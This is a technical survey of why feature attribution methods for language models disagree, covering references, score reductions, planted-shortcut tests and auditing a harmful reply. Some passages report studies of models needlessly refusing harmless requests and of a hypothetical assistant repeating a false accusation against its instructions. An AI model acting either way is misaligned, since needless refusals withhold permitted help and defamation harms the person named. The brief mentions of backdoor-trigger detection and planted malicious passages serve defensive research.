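Methods can measure effects accurately and still give different rankings because they use different references. Suppose a model computes X₁ + X₂, where X₁ averages 0 and X₂ averages 2, and the input is X₁ = 1, X₂ = 2.5.

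| Reference | Score of X₁ | Score of X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 2.5 |
| Average input | 1 | 0.5 |

X₂ ranks first with one reference and second with the other. But across many inputs, the two scores for X₂ always differ by 2, so they correlate perfectly. Koenen and Wright conclude that different references cause most of the disagreement, and that their results contradict the disagreement problem.

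The second conclusion goes too far. The data scientists in the interviews compared features within one prediction, and the order of features does change there. The simulations also used simple data without interactions between features. They don't cover the reduction of vectors that text models require, because each score concerned a single number.

### Wrong answers or different questions

Jukić and colleagues argue that a trained model can have only one true importance ranking for a decision, so when two methods disagree, at least one is wrong. Neely and colleagues doubt that a single ideal ranking exists. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) formalizes the second view. It shows that eight common methods, including LIME and integrated gradients, all approximate the model with a simpler function but use different neighbourhoods of the input and different measures of error. It also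 proves that no method can be faithful over every neighbourhood.

If attributions disagree because of estimation errors, methods that estimate the same quantity should sometimes disagree, and better estimates should bring their results closer. If the methods instead estimate different quantities, they should disagree even when every calculation is exact, and making them estimate the same quantity should remove the conflict.

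Logistic regression clearly shows that attributions can disagree without error. The gradient of its logit with respect to a feature is the feature's coefficient, and gradient times input is that coefficient times the feature's value. Both are exact, yet Krishna and colleagues found that they disagreed strongly. The coefficient gives the effect of changing the feature on the logit, while the product gives how much the feature's current value adds to the logit compared with a value of zero. Nguyen's experiment, which changed only the output score, also supports this explanation, though numerical error may have contributed to the disagreement.

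The best evidence of error comes from comparing Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. Both are meant to approximate the same Shapley values, which are averages over feature combinations and which KernelSHAP also estimates. Neely and colleagues found Kendall correlations between the two methods of only 0.04 to 0.18 on DistilBERT, a transformer. The correlations were 0.70 and 0.81 for two film-review datasets on a BiLSTM, an older type of network. At least one of the two approximations therefore seems to be inaccurate on DistilBERT.

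A fixed preference for certain words or positions would also be an error. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tests six methods for such preferences, partly with artificial sequences of full stops and commas, and treats the preferences as a possible cause of disagreement. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) examines whether each method consistently targets different classes of words. Such targeting would be harder to interpret, because a method can favour nouns either because it is biased or because it measures what nouns contribute.

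Other findings fit both readings. Jukić and colleagues trained models with a penalty that kept each word's hidden state close to its embedding. This raised the average Pearson correlation between methods from 0.31 to 0.57 for DistilBERT on one dataset. The penalty may have made the approximations more accurate, or it may have produced a simpler model in which different questions happen to have the same answer. Agreement between closely related methods is just as ambiguous, since they can address the same question or have the same error.

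Most of these measurements come from small classifiers. For language models, *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares 12 methods that score training examples instead of input tokens. Methods of the same type, such as gradient-based ones, agreed closely, but methods of different types were not reliable substitutes. The paper traces the disagreement to different definitions of similarity. Methods based on shared words picked up superficial features of the prompts, while those based on hidden states seemed to pick up patterns of behaviour. This result supports the second reading, although input attribution could behave differently.

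Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call the question of which explanation is correct "usually ill-posed". They ask researchers to state the assumptions behind a score, which they group into five choices: how to represent a missing feature, the reference, the path from the reference to the input, the distribution of perturbations, and the rule for passing scores back through a network. These choices don't include the rule for turning a word's vector into one number, so two text studies could match on all five and still get very different rankings because one used the mean and the other the L2 norm.

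Both readings are therefore right about some cases. To find out which applies in a particular case, a researcher can fix the output, the reference and the reduction, and see whether the disagreement remains. If it does, and both methods claim to estimate the same quantity, at least one estimate is wrong. Finding out which one requires an independent check. Deletion tests may not settle it, because *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* describes similar conflicts among the metrics themselves. Planting a known cause in the training data is a more direct check.

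## Which reductions find a cause that was planted in the data

If researchers plant a word in the training data and confirm that the model relies on it, a good attribution method should rank that word at or near the top. Bastings and colleagues built such a test for text classifiers, with debugging in mind. Sentiment classifiers trained on film reviews, for example, can learn to ignore most of a review that contains a rating such as "3 out of 10".

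Their protocol has six steps:

1. Choose a type of shortcut. With a single-token shortcut, one special token determines the label. With a token in context, it does so only if a second special token is also present. With an ordered pair, two special tokens mean one label in one order and the other label in the reverse order.
2. Copy some real examples, insert the special tokens at random positions and set the label that the shortcut requires. These copies make the training set 20 per cent larger. Build a separate test set in which every example contains the shortcut.
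3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same type on the original data.
4. Check that the first model gets nearly every shortcut example right, while the second does no better than chance.
5. Rank the tokens of each shortcut example with every attribution method.
6. Compute the precision, which is the share of the shortcut tokens that appear in the top k, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut.

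The special tokens appear nowhere in the original data. For the two-token shortcuts, the researchers also added just one of the tokens to some ordinary examples without changing the label, so a special token did not always signal a shortcut.

The experiments used BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network, on three datasets: single sentences from film reviews, full film reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. The models trained on mixed data averaged more than 99.9 per cent accuracy on the shortcut examples, while those trained on the original data got 50 per cent. This check is the protocol's main strength because it shows what the model relied on without removing anything from the input.

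### The same gradient, reduced in different ways

The table gives the range of precision over the three datasets. Every row except the last starts from the gradient of the label's score.

| | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 or L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.29–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Mean of the entries | 0.39–0.44 | 0.34–0.46 | 0.25–0.59 | 0.20–0.60 |
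| Dot product with the embedding | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| Random ranking | – | – | 0.00–0.06 | 0.01–0.10 |

On BERT, the L1 and L2 norms did equally well, finding almost every planted token. The mean and the dot product missed about half of the tokens or more. On the LSTM, the dot product beat the L2 norm in seven of the nine tests, tied in one and lost in one. The norm's precision on two-token shortcuts was about 0.5, which is what a method would get by always finding exactly one of the two tokens.

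Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy. This could explain why the norm works better on BERT, but not why the dot product works worse. Layer normalisation may explain the dot product's result, because it distorts gradient times input as described earlier. BERT normalises each token's vector before the first layer, and the LSTM has no such step.

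### Where the missed tokens ended up

Cancellation between positive and negative entries probably doesn't fully explain the mean's poor results, because it also shrinks the scores of ordinary tokens.

The published ranks suggest that much of the mean's error came from the sign of its scores. On full film reviews with a single-token shortcut, the mean ranked the planted token first in 41 per cent of cases on BERT, yet the token's average rank was 132. A random ranking averaged 120 in the LSTM version of this test, so the reviews are about 240 tokens long. For the overall average to be 132, the token's average rank in the other 59 per cent of cases must have been about 223, close to the bottom. The mean therefore seems to have given the planted token an extreme score in most reviews, but with an almost random sign.

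Averaging the entries of a gradient is the same, up to a constant factor, as taking its dot product with a vector of ones, and that direction has no particular meaning in embedding space. Ranking the tokens by the absolute value of the mean would probably have found many more of the planted tokens.

The dot product shows the same pattern on BERT. It ranked the token first in 59 per cent of these reviews, but in the rest the token's average rank was about 257, again near the bottom. BERT splits rare words into pieces, so its inputs are somewhat longer. The sign is wrong in those low-ranked cases, because a single-token shortcut always supports the label it was planted for. A developer who trusted these scores would have concluded that the shortcut counted against the prediction.

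Bastings and colleagues also blame the mean for a poor result reported by Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2021), who averaged the entries of gradients and integrated gradients and found single-token shortcuts in film-review sentences only 12 to 13 per cent of the time. The mean is probably part of the reason, but something else must have differed too, because the mean of the gradient reached 41 to 43 per cent on the same dataset when Bastings and colleagues tested it.

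Signed scores can work on BERT if the sign comes from removing words. LIME reached a precision of 0.98 to 1.00 on single-token shortcuts when it used 3,000 masked copies with an unknown-word token as the filler. On two-token shortcuts, its precision fell to between 0.59 and 0.88, well below that of the gradient norm. Integrated gradients depended heavily on its starting point. Starting from a mask token, it reached 0.69 to 0.99 on single-token shortcuts, but starting from a zero vector, it did no better than the dot product.

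### Finding a token and telling which way it pushed

These results favour an unsigned norm for BERT, but in DecompX's deletion tests, replacing class-specific scores with a norm made the results worse. The findings are compatible because the tests measure different things.

Suppose a review contains the word "wonderful" and a planted token that means "negative", and the model predicts "negative". The prediction depends on both words, so a norm that ranks both high is accurate. The same ranking scores worse on a deletion test, because removing "wonderful" makes "negative" more likely. The planted-shortcut test measures only whether the planted token comes first. Bastings and colleagues got very similar results in a version where the shortcut always contradicted the original label, which made opposing words common. The planted token apparently had a larger gradient than anything else in the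 text, which will not be true of every real cause.

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) measured importance and direction separately, though for features inside GPT-2 rather than for words. They trained a linear classifier to predict sentiment from sparse-autoencoder features and scored each feature's effect on the classifier. They then increased each feature inside GPT-2 and recorded the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful".

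| Rank correlation with | Size of the change | Signed change |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| The classifier's own weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |

The scores that were better at finding influential features did not indicate direction, and the weights that did better on direction were poor at finding those features. These correlations are fairly weak evidence about attribution, because the scores explain the added classifier while the changes were measured in GPT-2, and the two may use the features differently. Still, a method that passes one of these tests may fail the other.

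*AttributionLab* (2023) uses artificial settings in which the true effect of every feature is known, including its sign. It compares positive scores with the features that support the output, and negative scores with those that oppose it. An unsigned norm could not pass the negative half of this test because it produces no negative scores.

### Later tests on language models

BERT has about 110 million parameters and the LSTM about 5 million. Both are classifiers from well before 2025. Later studies have planted causes for larger language models, usually in the prompt instead of the training data.

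The closest counterpart is *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, which tests six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral families. Each prompt contains worked examples that fit two rules, plus one example that fits only the correct rule. In one task, "aa" becomes "aaaa" and "hh" becomes "hhhh", which could mean adding two letters or doubling them. The example "vvv" becoming "vvvvv" fits only adding two letters. An attribution method succeeds if it gives this example the highest score, or one of the two highest.

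All the gradient scores except integrated gradients were contrastive, comparing the correct answer with the answer under the other rule. The L1 norm usually did better than the dot product, and integrated gradients did worst. So even with a good contrast, a norm was the better way to find the decisive input, as it was on BERT. But gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models, and no method worked well on three of the six tasks. When Gemma 2 27B reasoned step by step before answering, the norm ranked the deciding example first only 12 per cent of the time and the dot product 15 per cent, compared with 10 per cent expected by chance. The norm ranked it in the top two 38 per cent of the time, and the dot product 30 per cent.

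Erasing one example at a time did best overall, but it was far from perfect because it is hard to plant an example that the model actually needs. In one task, the answer was either the letter at a fixed position or the odd one out, and one example showed which rule applied. When the researchers removed that example, Gemma 2 2B still answered 98 per cent of questions correctly under the fixed-position rule, but only 0.5 per cent under the odd-one-out rule. The model assumed the fixed-position rule by default, so it did not need the deciding example about half the time. Its overall accuracy without the example was about 49 per cent, which looks like chance, so an overall check like the one in step 4 would have missed the problem.

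Norms also work poorly on long prompts. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) looked for planted malicious passages among many harmless ones. One of their baselines scored each passage by adding up the L1 norms of its tokens' gradients. They found these scores noisy and less accurate than their own method, which measures how much a passage raises the probability of the output when it is added to different sets of other passages. In one set of tests, their method found 89 per cent of the planted passages.

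The method produces many measurements for each passage, so it also needs a reduction. Wang and colleagues average only the largest, for example the top 20 per cent. The passage "Alice is taller than Bob" has little effect on the answer "Alice is taller than Charlie" unless "Bob is taller than Charlie" is also present, so averaging all the measurements would hide its effect.

Averaging caused a similar problem in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), which traces invented facts to the training documents a model learned them from. The evidence was in a few tokens of each document, so averaging over the whole document diluted it. Keeping only the highest token scores and changing the loss function together raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, so the gain cannot be credited to the reduction alone.

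A large score can also be normal for a particular token. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) searches for a trigger token planted during fine-tuning by measuring how much the fine-tuning changed a layer's response to each token. Ranking tokens by the size of this change is unreliable because some tokens get large scores in every fine-tuned version of the same base model. Comparing each token's score with its scores in several clean versions corrects for this. A similar comparison might help with input norms, since the first token of a prompt often has an extreme norm regardless of the prompt's content.

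None of these studies repeats the full comparison of norm, mean and dot product on a recent large model. The norm's success on BERT is therefore a good reason to include it when searching for shortcuts, but not to rely on it alone.

### When scores do no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a popular family of methods can fail at finding shortcuts even when every calculation is exact. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

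- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a set of baseline inputs.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.

Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem also requires that the model could be any function in a rich class, including piecewise linear functions, which neural networks can represent. Some baseline values must also lie outside the small range around the input that the user is asking about.

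Suppose the user wants to tell two kinds of behaviour apart, such as whether the output rises or falls when a feature increases slightly. For any rule that decides from the scores alone,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the probability of recognising the first behaviour when it is present, and sensitivity is the same probability for the second. Each is calculated for the model that makes it lowest. A coin flip gives 0.5 for both, so no such rule is guaranteed to beat guessing.

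If a model f has only one feature, with value 1 and baseline 0, a complete method must give that feature the score f(1) − f(0).

| Behaviour near 1 | f(0) | f(1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Falling | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flat | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rising | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Three different behaviours get the same score, and a model that is sensitive to the feature gets a score of zero. The general proof works the same way. Whatever a model does near the input, its behaviour elsewhere can be chosen to produce any score, and linearity extends the argument to many features.

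When a model may be using a watermark on an X-ray as a shortcut, neither a high score nor a score of zero for the watermark establishes whether slightly changing its pixels would change the diagnosis. The plain gradient always gives the correct result for small enough changes, because it measures their effect on the model's output.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

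The theorem is consistent with the success of integrated gradients in some of the planted-shortcut tests. Each score in the table above correctly measures how the output compares with the output at the baseline. A developer who suspects a word usually wants to know what happens when the word is removed, not when its embedding changes slightly. A mask token is a reasonable substitute for the word's absence, which may be why it worked so much better as a baseline than a zero vector. The theorem doesn't cover gradient norms, because they are not complete, but they may still fail.

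Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model directly. They calculate that, for a model whose output changes only gradually, about 20,000 evaluations would detect a dependence on ten watermark pixels more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. Checking one suspicious word takes far fewer evaluations, because a developer can replace it in a few hundred texts and count how often the label changes. Attribution scores are then needed only to suggest which words to check.

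*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different limit: even for very simple functions, a single group of correlated features is enough to make scores for individual features fail. The paper proposes scoring groups instead. This could matter for the ordered-pair shortcut, where a norm can rank both planted tokens at the top, but two separate scores cannot show that the tokens' order determined the label.

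### Measures of faithfulness also disagree

Researchers call an attribution faithful if it accurately reflects how the model behaves, but they measure this in several ways. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* finds that these measures conflict on tabular data, which leaves users unsure which explanation to choose. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the criteria sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can conflict. Infidelity is the average squared error when the scores are used to predict how much a change in the input will change the output.

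Suppose a model's output is 3a + 2b, where a and b are both 1. One explanation gives the scores (6, 4) and another gives (2.4, 2.6).

| | Scores (6, 4) | Scores (2.4, 2.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in output after removing the top feature | 3 | 2 |
| Mean squared error for removing each feature alone | 6.5 | 0.36 |

The first explanation scores better on comprehensiveness and has the right order, while the second scores better on infidelity and has numbers closer to the true effects of 3 and 2. A norm-based score does not predict a change in the output, so infidelity is a poor test of it.

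Shanklin and colleagues argue that such criteria express the same general requirement but differ in the details. Each criterion specifies which changed inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good result for each comparison, and how to combine the results. Combining the results is another reduction, applied to the test instead of the attribution. They conclude that the intended use has to justify these choices.

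Some measures favour certain methods by design. Sarpong and Commey point out that checking whether scores add up to the change in output can't test a complete method, because a complete method always passes. Nguyen recommends that a deletion test change only the inputs that were allowed to receive scores, and measure the same output score the attribution was meant to explain.

An attribution method's score depends on the model as well as the measure. *Normalized AOPC* rescales deletion results because the raw values are misleading for comparing different models. Even after rescaling, the attribution method DecompX scored 0.75 on long Yelp reviews for a version of BERT but 0.44 for RoBERTa, a closely related model.

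Planted causes avoid some of these problems because the right answer is known, but which reduction does best can still depend on the measure. Bastings and colleagues report both precision and how far down the ranking a developer has to read to find every planted token. For the LSTM on toxic comments with an ordered pair, the mean of the gradient had slightly better precision over the top two words than the L2 norm, at 0.60 against 0.56. But to find both planted tokens, a developer would have to read 21 places down the mean's ranking and only 13 down the norm's.

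## Choosing a reduction to explain a harmful output

Suppose a member of a tennis club gives an assistant the club's newsletter and asks why the treasurer left. The newsletter falsely claims that the treasurer stole from the club, and a later note reports that an audit found no money missing. The developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) tell the assistant not to repeat unproven accusations. The assistant replies, "The treasurer stole from the club."

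An auditor who asks why the assistant wrote this could mean at least four things, and each calls for a different score.

| Question | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| What in the prompt mattered at all? | A norm, or a projection onto the Fisher direction |
| What pushed the model towards this answer and away from a refusal? | A signed contrastive score |
| What moved the model along an internal direction linked to refusal? | A signed projection onto that direction |
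| What accounts for the whole reply? | A signed score for the summed log-probability of its tokens |

### One reply, four explanations

The next table scores four parts of the prompt with invented numbers. The first three columns describe the model just before it writes its first word. The contrast compares the logit of "The", which opens the accusation, with the logit of "I", which would open "I can't confirm why the treasurer left." The first two columns come from the contribution vectors (−3, 4), (3, 1), (1.5, 2) and (−0.5, 1), and the first entry of each vector is the contrast.

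| | Norm | Contrast with a refusal | Projection onto refusal | Whole reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction about accusations | 5.0 | −3.0 | 2.0 | −2.5 |
| Question | 3.2 | 3.0 | −0.4 | 4.0 |
| False claim | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 9.0 |
| Audit note | 1.1 | −0.5 | 0.2 | −1.5 |

No two columns rank the four parts in the same order.

The instruction ranks first by norm, so the model did not simply overlook it. An auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for can start with a norm, because it also finds inputs that held the model back. The Fisher direction is a good choice when the model could have worded its reply in many ways. When Liu and colleagues had a Llama model translate a difficult phrase from Dante, its prediction was spread over several phrasings, so a score for one target word would have explained only one of them. But neither score has a sign, so an auditor who assumed that every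 input with a high norm contributed to the harm would remove the only safeguard in the prompt.

The contrasts add up to 1.0, so the accusation's first word scored slightly higher than the refusal's. The question contributed most to this lead, and the instruction reduced it. The logit of "The" alone would be a worse choice, because it includes an arbitrary part that cancels in a contrast. However, this contrast explains only the first word. The false claim gets only 1.5 because "The" could also have begun "The treasurer retired."

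In the third column, the false claim that supplied the accusation also moved the model towards refusal, perhaps because an accusation of theft resembles requests that the model learned to decline. The projections add up to 3.0, but this total means little without a scale. *EmoRSS* (2026), a study of needless refusals, divides the projection by its standard deviation over ordinary requests. Doing the same here would let an auditor see whether a shift of 3.0 is unusual.

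The false claim dominates the last column because the model would hardly have written "stole" without it. The log-probability of a reply is a sum over its tokens y_1, …, y_T:

log p(reply | prompt) = Σ_t log p(y_t | prompt, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

With dot products of gradient and embedding, a prompt token's score for the whole reply is the sum of its scores for the individual reply tokens. This does not hold for norms. The sum includes scores for harmless words in the reply. If the accusation were one sentence in a page of club news, the other sentences could dominate the total, so the auditor should add up only the scores for the accusation's tokens.

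An auditor who wants to correct the source of the accusation should therefore look at the last column, which points to the newsletter. The contrast is more useful for finding out what outweighed the instruction and why it failed.

### Recognising harm and refusing

We can use a projection to answer the question about refusal only if the direction represents refusal. Many researchers find a direction by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones. That direction may capture whether the model recognises harm, which it can do without refusing.

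Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, measured harm recognition and refusal separately in 18 pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each pair had a base model and a version trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They trained probes on the output of individual layers to tell harmful from harmless prompts. They also measured how far each attention or feed-forward layer shifted the prediction towards refusal words, and how much larger the shift was for harmful prompts.

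The probes already worked on the base models, and further training did not systematically improve them. But the feed-forward layers' extra push towards refusal on harmful prompts grew in all 18 pairs. A direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts could therefore exist in a model that rarely refuses anything. For an audit, it is safer to compare prompts the model refused with prompts it answered, as *EmoRSS* does.

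The position at which refusal is measured also matters. In six models that reason before answering, the feed-forward layers' push towards refusal stayed weak a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, then jumped at the start of the visible answer, although the probes could detect harmful prompts throughout. An auditor who measured this push only in the middle of the reasoning would miss most of it.

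### The Attribution Contract

Nguyen argues that attribution scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until someone states the question they answer. He calls this statement an Attribution Contract. It has five elements, whose initials spell SCOPE:

- **Score:** the quantity to explain, such as a logit or a log-probability.
- **Conditioning:** what stays fixed during the calculation.
- **Output:** the token or stretch of text to explain.
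- **Process:** how the model generates text, for example from left to right or by repeatedly refining a whole draft.
- **Eligible features:** the inputs that can receive a score.

In the last column of the treasurer example, the output is the full reply and the score is its summed log-probability. The process runs from left to right with the reply's tokens fixed, and only the prompt can receive scores.

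Fixing a variable can change the quality of the scores as well as their meaning. In the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE, Nguyen fixed the choice of sub-networks along the integrated gradients path, which reduced the median error in the sum of the scores from 47 to 17 per cent.

An audit should also state its reduction, the rule that turns a token's vector into one number, because the contract's five elements don't include it. Two auditors could agree on the full contract and still get different rankings if one took a norm and the other a dot product.

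### Mistaking the model's own words for the cause

When the model predicts "stole", its input includes the words it has already written, "The treasurer". If those words can receive scores, they may account for a large share of the total.

Nguyen measured this share in the OLMoE experiment described earlier, in which answers had at most 16 tokens. The generated prefix received 29 per cent of the attribution (by absolute value), the question 25 per cent and the system prompt 10 per cent. The remaining 36 per cent went to tokens that mark the chat format, much of it to the attention sink at the beginning of the text. The prefix's share would probably be larger in longer replies, because they have longer prefixes.

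These scores are a valid explanation of the next token. Nguyen gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help to predict "noir", but "black" accounts for its meaning. He uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for treating a high score for the prefix as evidence that the prompt mattered little. In the treasurer case, an auditor who made this mistake would conclude that the model had invented the theft and would leave the newsletter uncorrected.

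To measure the prompt's influence, the auditor keeps the prefix at its actual value and scores only the prompt tokens. With integrated gradients, removing the prefix scores afterward does not give the same result. Nguyen compared the prompt tokens' rankings with and without a fixed prefix and found a rank correlation of 0.63 and a top-5 overlap of 0.56. The rankings differ because a fixed prefix does not vary along the path from the blank input to the real one. Gradient times input uses only the gradient at the real input, so its scores for prompt tokens would stay the same.

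Fixing the prefix also leaves out the question's influence through earlier words in the reply. If the question led the model to begin with "The treasurer", and that opening made "stole" more likely, a score for "stole" alone omits this indirect effect. Adding up the scores over the whole reply helps, because the total includes the question's influence on the opening words.

### How often a usable contrast exists

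A contrastive score needs an alternative that would really have led to a better reply. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues show how hard it can be to find one. They studied wrong answers on standard benchmarks instead of harmful outputs, but an audit would need much the same procedure:

1. Four language models each propose the first token at which an answer went wrong. People then check the proposals on which at least two models agree.
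2. The researchers look for the highest-ranked alternative that puts the answer back on course when it replaces the wrong token.
3. They keep the pair only if the logits differ by more than 1, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as likely as the alternative.
4. They attribute the difference to the input with AttnLRP, a method that passes a score back through the network layer by layer. Each input token gets a signed score.

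The failures came from Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Failures | Share with a usable pair |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 (long tasks with tools) | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus (writing code) | 270 | 19.6% |

The main obstacle was finding a suitable alternative, and the researchers dropped about two thirds of all failures on IFEval and GAIA2 because they could not find one. On EvalPlus, they also dropped 43 per cent because they could not identify the wrong token.

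In most failures on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus that had a usable pair, the input scores alone revealed a recognisable cause. Most often, a relevant token had too little influence. For example, one prompt asked for a travel plan without commas, but the smallest model soon wrote a comma. The word "commas" in the instruction did not count against writing a comma in that model, although it clearly did in the 4-billion-parameter model.

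The method did worse on MATH, where many failures remained unexplained even after the researchers traced the scores through the layers. In one case, the model was calculating 1.0175 to the power of 20 and had written "1.4", then chose 0 instead of 1 as the next digit. The cause was probably a faulty calculation inside the model, which a ranking of prompt tokens cannot show.

Whether a token had "too little" influence is partly a matter of judgement. Two annotators judged whether the scores explained each failure. Before discussing their categories, they agreed in only 47 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark. Afterwards, they agreed in 88 per cent of cases on EvalPlus. The choice of alternative mattered less, because across 12 failures, other plausible alternatives shared an average of 7.5 of the ten strongest supporting tokens with the original choice.

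The strict selection favours failures that depend on a single token. Some harmful replies may be like this, since a different first word can start a refusal. But a reply that becomes harmful gradually may have no such token. Tan and colleagues leave errors that build up over several steps for future work.

### What should stand for a refusal

The natural alternative to a harmful reply is a refusal, but models can refuse in many ways. For a single model, one token can represent refusal. In *SDialog* (2025), Llama 3 8B assigned the first token "I" an average probability of 0.95 on harmful requests, while the most likely first token on harmless requests was "Here", at 0.26. But "I" can also begin a helpful answer, so contrasting the harmful output with "I" partly measures the evidence for writing in the first person.

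A longer phrase is more specific but misses other wordings. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses the log-probability of "I can't", counting both forms of the apostrophe. This phrase covered about 88 per cent of the refusals by Llama 3.2 3B in a labelled set of replies, but a refused prompt scored higher than an answered one only about 76 per cent of the time. The phrase would fail for the model in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, which nearly always opened its refusals with "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023".

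Other researchers use sets of tokens, which requires another reduction. Weng and colleagues compare refusal tokens with tokens that open a compliant answer by taking the log of the ratio between the two sets' total probabilities, as in the earlier comparison of token groups. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) instead averages the ten highest logits in each set and subtracts one average from the other.

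The two formulas can give opposite answers about whether a model is about to refuse. Suppose the two refusal tokens have logits of 10 and 0, and the two compliance tokens both have 6. The log ratio is 3.3 in favour of refusal, which means a refusal token is about 27 times as likely as a compliance token. The averages are 5 for refusal and 6 for compliance, which favours compliance. For an audit, the log ratio seems better because one likely wording is enough for a refusal, and the average gives weight to wordings the model would almost never use.

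Fixed lists also transfer poorly between models. Park and colleagues computed a score from 26 refusal and 21 compliance words and phrases, then compared it with a projection onto each model's refusal direction. The two were related as expected in 10 of 12 test conditions. Both exceptions involved Qwen2.5 7B, for which the average correlation was about zero. Their method splits phrases into separate tokens, so including "Step 1" in the compliance list makes every "1" count as compliance.

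Researchers can derive the set from the model's behaviour. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) selects first tokens that are common in replies to harmful prompts and distinctive of those replies, separately for each language. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without a system prompt that strongly encourages refusal. The tokens whose probability rises most are candidates for the set.

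A set of tokens also needs a control, because a layer might raise many unrelated words too. Weng and colleagues repeated their measurement with 16 matched sets of other words. In the models with further training, feed-forward layers pushed towards the refusal words 4.2 times as strongly as towards a typical control set. In the base models the ratio was 1.1, so the score hardly distinguished refusal words from other words.

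All these sets cover only the start of a refusal. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that attribution patching, which estimates the effects of internal components, works well for single-token outputs but poorly for refusals that span several tokens. An auditor could write out a full refusal and subtract its summed log-probability from that of the harmful reply. This avoids choosing an opening token, but the result depends on how the refusal is worded, so the auditor should try several wordings.

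### Words that trigger needless refusals

Researchers have used attribution to study the opposite failure, where a model refuses a harmless request because of an alarming word. In *EVOREFUSE* (2025), a gradient method gave "dangerous" and "explode" high scores when Llama 3.1 8B received a request for "a dangerous cake that could explode with flavor". Across the paper's test prompts, words such as "Manipulate", "Exploit" and "Fraud" consistently scored highest. The paper concludes that the model relies on shortcuts instead of the meaning of the whole request.

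*Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025) compares such words across models. Qwen and Gemma models often reacted to the tokens "sneak" and "ians", while Llama models reacted to a more varied set. A fragment like "ians" could come from many words, so an auditor would have to check the original prompts to see what the models were reacting to.

Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, tested how well attribution finds the words that cause a model to refuse harmless prompts. They wrote 340 such prompts, including "How to strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights?", and marked the words likely to cause a refusal. They then compared these with the words that three attribution methods highlighted for Llama 3.1 8B.

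| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.76 |
| Masking one word at a time | 0.71 |

These figures show agreement with what people expected to cause a refusal. Unlike tests with planted shortcuts, they do not establish that the model relied on the marked words. Llama 3.1 8B answered 91.6 per cent of the harmless prompts, so most of the marked words did not trigger a refusal. An attribution method could score well just by favouring alarming words.

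The real trigger may also be harmless wording, which a list of alarming words would miss. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) takes harmful requests from a model's safety training and removes the explicitly harmful words. The remaining phrasing can trigger refusals because the model learned to refuse requests that contained it. Harmless requests that the model refused had hidden states closer to those of such phrases than the requests it accepted did.

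### Causes that prompt scores cannot show

The model's reaction to the phrasing in the prompt comes from training, so prompt scores cannot explain where that reaction came from. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) traces undesirable outputs to training examples by comparing hidden states and their gradients, and can also identify phrases within an example. If the assistant had repeated an accusation that appeared only in its training data, none of the prompt scores would have identified the source.

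*Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) measures how much of the prompt's effect on a harmful output passes through each layer of the model, then through individual attention and feed-forward blocks and single neurons. This helps a developer find where in the model the failure occurred, but a user who wants to know which document to correct still needs scores for the prompt.

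Sometimes the score comes from a different model than the one that wrote the output. *SafeLLM* (2025) finds harmful tokens by removing each token from a text and measuring how far an evaluator's toxicity rating falls. In the treasurer's case, this test would probably pick out "stole" in the reply. That would identify the word that made the reply harmful, but it wouldn't explain why the assistant wrote it.

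### Checking the suspected input

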